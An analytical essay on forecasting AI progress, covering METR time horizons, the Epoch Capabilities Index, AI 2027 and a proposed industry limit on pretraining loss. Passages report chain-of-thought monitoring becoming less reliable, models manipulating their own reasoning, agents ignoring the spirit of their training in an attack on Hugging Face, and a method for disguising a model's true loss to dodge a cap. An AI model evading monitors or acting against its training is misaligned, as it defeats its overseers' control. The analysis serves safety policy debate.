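Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same mistake in his own work. In March 2025 he published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026, and they underestimated progress. Superforecasters underestimated it even more. When progress is speeding up, a long-run average biases forecasts towards late dates, which is the dangerous direction for safety planning, even though using the average looks cautious.

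### Running out of hard tasks

A task suite can measure a model's capability well only if the model fails a good number of the tasks. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide because the model completed nearly all the tasks in METR's suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but to time each one, somebody has to spend days doing it. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that at one stage only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that determined the trend, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon considerably. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity exercises and machine learning tasks, which AI companies deliberately train on.

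Some of these errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. This changed the doubling time by at most 10%, but it changed the horizons by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which the reanalysis did not test.

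*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a problem with using task length to measure AI progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4 to 30 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so the gain over those 19 months took relatively little improvement. Keeping up the same doubling time afterwards took faster improvement, which the straight line on METR's chart doesn't show.

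METR extended its task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The 20 November update includes much longer tasks and open-ended ones that require judgement. Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

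Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference. It works best where a program can check the answer, and automatic checking also made the original suite practical. METR's trend line therefore describes the kind of work on which models were likely to improve fastest. This seriously limits its use for predicting when AI will choose good research directions. It matters less for predicting hacking ability, because an intruder can easily tell whether a break-in worked.

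### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a version of which Anthropic uses in its safety policy, combines many existing benchmarks. Any single benchmark is useful only for a while, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. Epoch AI joins them using a method from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

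$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A program chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that they match the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, provided that other models connect the tests they took.

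The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and sets all other scores relative to these two, so a score of 160 does not indicate twice the capability of a score of 80.

In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting *reasoning models*, starting with OpenAI's first in September 2024, and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. Extended to January 2027, the reasoning line reaches 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The width of that interval equals nearly nine months of progress at the reasoning models' rate. The other line would reach only about 147, a score OpenAI's o3 had already achieved in April 2025.

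An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated from the data when the slope changed. It put the acceleration, from about 8 points a year to 15, in April 2024, but the speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold and the date from March 2023 to August 2024. Even the latest of those dates is before the first reasoning model. The early date may be an artefact, because the analysis forced the two lines to meet. In the later analysis, which did not, the reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other, and forcing the lines to meet would make a sudden jump of that size look like an earlier bend. METR's horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI did not test whether a smoothly accelerating curve would fit better than two straight lines, and if it would, the present line is already too shallow.

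Whatever its exact date, the bend is evidence of a weakness in extrapolating trends. In mid-2024 the data fit a straight line well and gave forecasters no reason to expect the slope to double. They could have anticipated the change only by knowing what companies were doing with reinforcement learning. A trend line reflects the methods developers used during the period it covers, and it stops holding when they find better ones.

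Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that a change of slope means much. One degree of temperature is always the same amount of extra heat, but no measure of AI capability has equal units like this, so stretching the upper part of the scale can turn steady progress into acceleration. This is a fair objection to headlines about exponential improvement, and an awkward one for Anthropic's policy, which treats a doubled pace of progress as a threshold. It matters less for forecasting when models will pass a particular test, because rescaling the axis doesn't change the date.

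### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. *AI 2027* relied partly on METR's trend, but it projected *superexponential* growth, with each doubling taking less time than the last. The usual argument for this is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a three-year one, so at some level of skill the length of a task should stop mattering.

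The assumption has enormous effects. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time, all the remaining doublings, infinitely many of them, fit into

$$\frac{4}{0.1} = 40\ \text{months}.$$

With a constant doubling time of four months, 40 months brings only ten doublings. The two curves are hard to tell apart from a few years of noisy data, though their forecasts soon differ greatly.

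Early results fell short of the scenario. A commenter on tdko's Shortform noted that the scenario's line had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon METR had measured by the turn of the year, succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around five hours, so the line was almost certainly too high.

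The AI Futures Project has kept the time horizon but made it part of a larger model. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will reach the level of an *automated coder*, at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group chooses the time horizon such a system would need, then uses METR's data to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it, so the forecast again depends on compute.

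*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. On a plain exponential, the shorter required horizon removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. If the current 80% horizon were one hour and a working year were 2,000 hours, the faster doubling would save 16 months. The forecast depends only partly on the measured trend, because nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs.

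Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Their new preferred method extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate the doubling time of uplift minus one, so going from a 1.5-fold to a 2-fold speed-up counts as one doubling. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but harder for outsiders to observe.

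In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, an AI that would replace a company's whole human research staff will arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

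One assessment of one company is limited evidence for such a large revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Epoch AI's public scores also show Anthropic's progress speeding up. Its best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the record across all companies kept rising at about 14 points a year. Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the start of the faster period and slightly ahead at the end, so some of its acceleration may have been catching up.

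In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes at first accepting METR's main findings and later growing uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. Tadepalli argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly expect the obstacles to come after that stage, for example in collecting data about other kinds of work, and METR's assessment doesn't address those obstacles.

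### Naam's comparison with real work

The day after METR's November update, the writer Ramez Naam attacked the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). He compares the trend lines with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their agents perform on the companies' own work. Converting the best ECI score of 1 September into a METR-style horizon gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. If the conversion uses each company's own model instead, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. For *AI 2027*, the ratios are 111 and 114. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

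METR had warned that horizons on real work could differ from those on its benchmark. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are new to each task. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across the economy. A 133-fold gap is about seven doublings. If both horizons double every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 28 months, which would delay a forecast but not overturn it.

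In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections, beginning with whether the ECI is the right measure. The conversion from ECI scores to time horizons is shaky, since it produces horizons well beyond the 16 hours at which METR's old suite became unreliable.

Another is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the tasks handed to an agent can't be done as described, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5. The shortfall looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), one of Naam's main sources, estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, which is still far below a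 working week, but by a factor of perhaps 15 rather than 133. The 80% figure will matter more to a company that wants to delegate work unsupervised, but the 50% figure may matter more to somebody worried about misuse, because an attacker can often try again.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam calls this irresponsible. But Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by less than a point on the public index in June.

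The difference in slope is the more serious part of the criticism, because a constant gap would only shift the forecast date. Establishing whether the gap is widening will take more internal data than four months from one company. Staff may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon. Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can reliably do at work today.

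### If compute slows down

A trend line based on release dates doesn't include compute, but all its data come from a period when developers were increasing compute quickly. Scaling laws give some reason to expect that more compute will keep improving models, but they don't explain why a particular amount should produce a five-hour horizon. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that inputs will keep growing and that abilities will keep responding as before.

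A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the time horizon grows as a power of effective compute, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms worth another factor of 3, the rates used earlier for the company policies. On a logarithmic scale, training compute supplies

$$\frac{\ln 4.5}{\ln 4.5 + \ln 3} = 58\%$$

of the growth. If it stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of 4 months would become 9.5 months. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would take about four and a half years instead of just under two.

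Algorithmic progress might slow too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that some improvements may work only at larger scales, so developers who could not train larger models would not benefit from them. Researchers also need compute to test ideas. Tadepalli considers growth in this experimental compute a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration, and says METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of it. If Tadepalli is right, a chip shortage could slow progress even at a company not planning a larger training run. In the extreme case where algorithmic progress depends entirely on growing compute, halving the growth rate of compute would double the time each doubling takes.

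Davidson sees some evidence against compute bottlenecks. AI labour has apparently helped to double the pace of research without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. METR said it foresaw no bottlenecks, but Davidson still thinks they could appear later.

Capabilities could also improve more slowly even while total compute keeps growing, because companies can't keep increasing the share they use for reinforcement learning. When that share was small, a company could multiply it many times over in a year. Once it is large, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. Part of the faster trend since 2024 may come from this one-time shift, in which case the trend would slow once the shift ends.

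## The 2026 proposal to limit pretraining loss

Companies that want to slow down AI development need to agree on where to stop. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to set that point, an approach that relies on loss predicting capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

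### Pachocki's figures

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from pretraining, so he considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI. Code shows why this is plausible. To predict the next token of an unfamiliar program, a model often has to work out what the program is for, what its variables contain and what the programmer would do next.

OpenAI has privately tracked its models' perplexity since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured perplexity on internal code kept out of the training data. The losses below come from Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns are calculated from these losses.

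| | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

These losses are far below the 1.94 estimated for Chinchilla, but Chinchilla's loss was for ordinary text, and code is usually easier to predict. The chart also omits training compute, so outsiders can't use it to check a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it fascinating how well the losses match the models' perceived performance, but would like to see the same chart plotted against FLOP.

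*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises four problems that Pachocki acknowledged with his proposal. Losses are hard to compare between companies. Loss also isn't tied to the tests that lead to practical decisions, so knowing that a model has reached 0.70 doesn't settle which safeguards it needs. It doesn't capture advances made outside pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test text. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 31% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss is 0.50, but 73% if it is 0.65.

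An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), gives a reason to limit pretraining in particular. It says that OpenAI monitors its reasoning models by reading their *chains of thought*, the intermediate steps they write before answering. OpenAI avoids training directly on these steps so that models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in them. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning for a monitor to read. Pretraining loss roughly measures what a model can do without written reasoning, since writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower it.

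### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, put the idea more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that AI should increase people's power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

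Altman and Brockman also argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. So they want limits on intelligence itself, as well as on particular dangerous abilities. Loss suits that aim better than a test of hacking or biology, because it doesn't depend on a list of dangers. But loss on OpenAI's code has no obvious human equivalent, so someone would still have to decide which loss corresponds to an AI that is too far ahead of people.

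Neither OpenAI essay gives outsiders a role in checking the limits, according to The Rupture Brief. In September, Pachocki had called for mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Companies could adopt a loss limit much sooner than a government could pass a law, but each company would then be checking its own compliance.

### The fall in 2026

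METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses in OpenAI's chart, which bends sharply, and puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the break and about 0.156 nats a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranged from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR drew the trend.

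Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take five or six months at the recent rate and about three years at the old one, so the two rates lead to very different plans. Pachocki thought another rapid series of fundamental pretraining advances was conceivable as soon as 2027.

When loss began falling faster in early 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index both stayed on their existing trends. Before that, OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Yet the slope of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled during that time, and OpenAI set many of the records.

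One explanation is that OpenAI applied several years of pretraining improvements at once. From 2023 to 2025, reinforcement learning gave such large gains that the company had less reason to train better base models. Its researchers may have kept finding ways to improve pretraining during that time without using them in a new model. In that case, the rate of 0.156 nats a year partly reflects this backlog, and loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. This fits the jump that began with GPT-5.3, but people outside OpenAI can't check when the company discovered each improvement.

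The shape may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI acknowledged that its set of held-out code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement had produced the bend. Mowshowitz doubts this. He also reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it split text into tokens. If the new method split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as a whole as well as GPT-4 did would have a loss of $0.91/0.95 = 0.96$ per token, so a better model could have appeared no better. This error could help explain the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its method again.

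Ord also objected that recent models train more on code. A model can get better at predicting code without becoming much more intelligent in general, so a test made only of code would exaggerate its progress. Tests on other kinds of text would help settle this for OpenAI's models. In a set of publicly available models, losses on code, web text and other material moved closely together.

METR proposed a different explanation in a research note on 5 December, described by Techkoll. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem or correct a mistake, and improving this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss hardly changes. The capability indices allow models to use many tokens, while the loss measures one prediction at a time. If OpenAI mostly improved token use up to 2025 and mostly improved the base models in 2026, the indices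 could have risen steadily throughout. METR calls this a possible explanation, and the note had less review than METR's usual research.

This explanation is the most useful for judging Pachocki's proposal because it accounts for both mismatches. It is also worrying, because if the two kinds of progress have alternated so far, capability could rise faster than either trend suggests when a company makes both at once.

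### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thought basing a limit on it had three drawbacks: loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, companies can easily manipulate it, and the limit would push them towards a more dangerous kind of training.

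His evidence for the first compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3, yet scores 12 points lower. If companies had agreed in 2024 not to go below a loss of 0.90, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which are stronger models.

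Loss still matters in these figures. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher with a loss only 0.028 lower. This is only one pair of models, and they differed in more than loss, but the result is consistent with pretraining and reinforcement learning both adding ability and loss measuring only what pretraining adds.

In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. METR found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. So for a time OpenAI pulled ahead in capability even though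 its loss was flatter. Because each company measured loss on its own code, the levels can't be compared, but the trends are still informative.

Loss can also mislead in a way that has nothing to do with post-training. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the lower perplexity. A more confident model comes out ahead only if its accuracy rises enough to justify its confidence. Consider two models that answer questions with two options:

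| | How often it is right | Probability it gives its preferred answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Model B | 85% | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Model A is right more often but has the higher loss, because it gives its answer a probability near 1 even when the answer is wrong, and the loss on each such mistake is 4.6 nats. A limit of 0.45 would block model B and allow model A. Over a large body of text, this effect is probably much smaller than that of reinforcement learning, since pretraining penalises overconfidence at every token. The effect could still matter near a limit, where companies would be arguing over hundredths of a nat.

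### How much a limit would slow progress

If companies can improve models without lowering their loss, a cap on loss will slow them down without stopping them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated by how much, using 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after its training data ended, corrected for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted

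$$\text{ECI} = a - bL + ct$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, $t$ is the finished model's release date in years, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores.

The constant $c$, the rate of progress at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Over two years, models at the public frontier would gain about 27 points without a cap and 14 with one.

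Ivanov concludes that, if the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity "can at most halve" the speed of AI progress. He doesn't consider this a reason to reject the proposal, since half speed might be the right speed. The result was nearly the same whether he measured loss on web text, code or miscellaneous material, which is some evidence against Ord's worry about code. But he didn't test OpenAI's models, and he studied how loss relates to capability, not why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly in 2026.

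There is good reason to doubt that the 52% would hold under a real cap. The developers Ivanov studied had no cap on loss, so they divided their effort between pretraining and other ways of improving their models. Under a cap, they would move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning and to letting models compute for longer, and progress at fixed loss would probably speed up. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came at almost the same loss, which suggests that a cap at roughly that level would hardly have slowed the company.

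The true figure could also be lower than 52%. During the 18 months Ivanov studied, developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't do indefinitely. Further reinforcement learning may also need better base models to be worthwhile. If so, gains at a fixed loss would shrink the longer the cap lasted, and the cap could slow progress by more than half, which Ivanov gives as the maximum. The developers of public models can also learn from the leading companies' published methods and outputs, whereas the leaders have nobody ahead of them to copy.

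Larsen and colleagues are less optimistic about the cap because they find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably help build smarter AI without breaking the limit. A cap that halves the average speed of progress would offer little protection if the remaining progress led directly to automated research.

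### Manipulating the measure

Until November 2026, OpenAI had no reason to make its perplexity look worse than it was. Under a limit, a company would benefit from reporting a higher loss than its model could achieve, and loss is easy to raise. Both Ivanov and Larsen's group use the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so one such token in the test makes its average loss infinite, although the model could still be extremely capable.

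An auditor would notice that, but a company could do the same thing less crudely. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70 and the limit is 0.75. The company alters the model's output so that 95% of the probability follows its real predictions and the other 5% is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. This multiplies the probability of nearly every right token by 0.95, which raises the loss by

$$-\ln 0.95 = 0.05.$$

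The model now meets the limit, but anyone who can undo the last step can recover the original model. An auditor who could briefly retrain the model would also undo that step. Larsen and colleagues suggest this kind of check, along with reading the company's training code and data.

They also describe changes that may not count as cheating. A company could train its model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and such a model might do badly on a test of predicting the next token. The company could also split text in an unusual way, or add training data that raises the loss on the test. Each of these might have a legitimate purpose, so the auditors would have to judge what the company intended as well as what it did.

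The lack of comparable losses between companies is easier to fix, at least in theory. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so Kaplan could not say which company's loss was lower. Larsen's group thinks a third party could quite easily assemble a shared test. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies aren't needed at first, because the change between models from the same company matters most. A rule that no company may go below its own lowest loss wouldn't require such comparisons. But it would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when the rule took effect, and on current evidence outsiders can't tell which company that is.

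A limit also allows unused progress to build up. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods, which somebody could leak or steal, and a company could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted. If a limit of 0.76 lasted a year and knowledge of pretraining improved as quickly as in 2026, the next model could reach about 0.60, passing through the whole range that Pachocki considers the next dangerous one. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because researchers learn a good deal from the large training runs that the limit would forbid. Larsen and colleagues recommend restricting progress in pretraining algorithms as well. They still favour the limit as proposed, provided that a reasonable third party decides whether companies have met it, because delay is valuable even if some of it is lost later.

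### Which kind of training is more dangerous

Kaplan's last objection is that companies barred from improving pretraining will expand reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". This objection is potentially the most damaging, because if it is correct, a limit would be worse than no limit.

*An Alien Mind* supports both sides. Pachocki writes that a model that starts with well-intentioned thoughts can learn, with enough training on very hard goals, to bend those thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour works on average but is brittle in unfamiliar situations. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of their other training. A cap that led companies to do much more reinforcement learning could therefore make models less trustworthy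 at the same level of ability.

Much of the ability a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on written reasoning, which a monitor can read, whereas ability gained from pretraining needs no written reasoning. On this argument, if two models have the same capability score, the one with the higher pretraining loss is safer because it is easier to monitor.

It is doubtful that this advantage would survive a cap. Pachocki lists better pretraining as only one of three reasons monitoring is getting harder. Another is that models mix their reasoning with tool use and conversation, which developers have to supervise. The third is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Much more reinforcement learning on long, complicated tasks would plausibly make the last two problems worse. Developers could test this by giving copies of one base model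 different amounts of reinforcement learning and measuring how often a monitor catches each copy misbehaving. If the monitor did steadily worse as reinforcement learning increased, Kaplan's objection would be very strong. If it did about as well on every copy, a limit on pretraining would preserve something valuable.

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures to a limit on loss alone. The combination includes tests of finished models, independent testers, and evaluators based inside the companies, and he thinks regulatory scrutiny could deter companies from manipulating the figures. Neither loss nor a capability index measures whether a model is inclined to misuse its abilities, but he also published preliminary misalignment scores that address this gap. His combination still relies on capability tests, which come late and depend on the testers' effort.

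### A warning and a limit

Pretraining loss works better as a warning than as a limit, mainly because a warning is still useful when it is incomplete. Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, before they turn the base model into a useful product, and can forecast it from small models before the run begins. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a compute threshold doesn't. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, called it much better than compute alone for this reason, though not necessarily the right metric for pacing. This advantage matters in practice, since Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Capability tests can catch progress from reinforcement learning that loss misses, and a company has much less reason to distort its loss if it only has to publish the figure than if it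 had to stay under a limit.

Specific abilities cannot be predicted from loss alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had kept the scale private, so nobody outside could have made such a prediction, and the remark is a little unfair if taken literally. But it raises a serious doubt about whether loss predicts capability. OpenAI had the figures for years, yet Pachocki published the link between 0.76 and new mathematics only after the mathematics had been produced. Du and colleagues likewise had to train models past a loss of about 2.2 to find that some exam scores began to rise there. Lower loss has generally meant more ability, other things being equal, but people have matched particular abilities to loss values only afterwards.

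Yudkowsky's point weakens the case for a limit less than the case for a forecast, because a company that doesn't know what capabilities it will find at a loss of 0.70 has a reason to stop before getting there. Larsen and colleagues take roughly this view. They aren't very concerned about the unknown floor or the missing link to specific tests, because those problems affect when to slow down, and they think the case for slowing down now is already clear. Someone who disagrees has no way to choose between limits of 0.75 and 0.70, and companies would probably choose whichever suited their plans.

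Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI could reach within months at its recent pace. People can check this prediction, but as stated, almost any impressive result would confirm it. To be useful, it would need to specify the abilities, the tests and the amount of post-training allowed, and OpenAI would need to publish it before training the model.

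## Whether deep learning science changed safety practice here

People have used scaling laws for safety in very different ways, from scheduling tests to choosing a number for a statute. A use should count as a transfer from science to safety practice only if it meets four conditions:

1. The finding came from research on how neural networks learn.
2. Somebody used it in a safety decision.
3. The decision would have been different without it.
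4. The finding was correct for that use.

Scaling laws plainly came from such research. The table applies the other conditions to their main uses.

| Use | Safety decision | Different without the laws? | Correct for that use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 | None that OpenAI named | – | Yes for loss, mostly for coding |
| Test intervals in company policies | When to test a model | Probably, at least for unusually large runs | Doubtful, since the laws don't say what interval is safe |
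| Compute thresholds in law | Which developers have extra duties | Possibly not | Roughly, as a first filter |
| Forecasts of transformative AI | Indirect at most | The dates would have changed | The 2020 data exponent was wrong, and nobody has tested the bridges |
| Limit on pretraining loss | None yet | – | Disputed |

The company policies are the best candidate for a safety practice that scaling laws changed. Anthropic's definition of effective compute depends on a fitted relation between compute and performance. Without one, the company would probably have scheduled tests by the calendar or by release. But its calendar rule would usually have triggered a test before the effective compute rule did, so the scaling law mattered mainly for unusually large training runs.

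### Why loss might follow a power law

A safety team could use a good theory of scaling laws to decide when to stop trusting a fitted curve. Researchers have several theories but have not settled on one. The safety research agenda *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations and called the causes poorly understood.

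*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* starts with the simplest case, in which a model of fixed size trains on more and more data. Chance differences between training sets matter less and less, and the loss approaches the best the model can do. The remaining gap shrinks as $1/D$, where $D$ is the amount of data, so the exponent is 1 whatever the data contains. This is called *variance-limited* scaling, and experiments on several kinds of network matched it closely.

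Language models improve much more slowly than that. The theory's explanation is that their loss is *resolution-limited*. Real data lies on a *manifold*, a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions inside the much larger space of possible inputs. A model divides this surface into small regions and makes an approximate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes $2^d$ times as many of them, and so $2^d$ times as much data or as many parameters. If the loss falls as the fourth power of the width, which is typical when the model is accurate to a straight-line approximation in each region, then

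$$L - L_\infty \propto D^{-4/d}.$$

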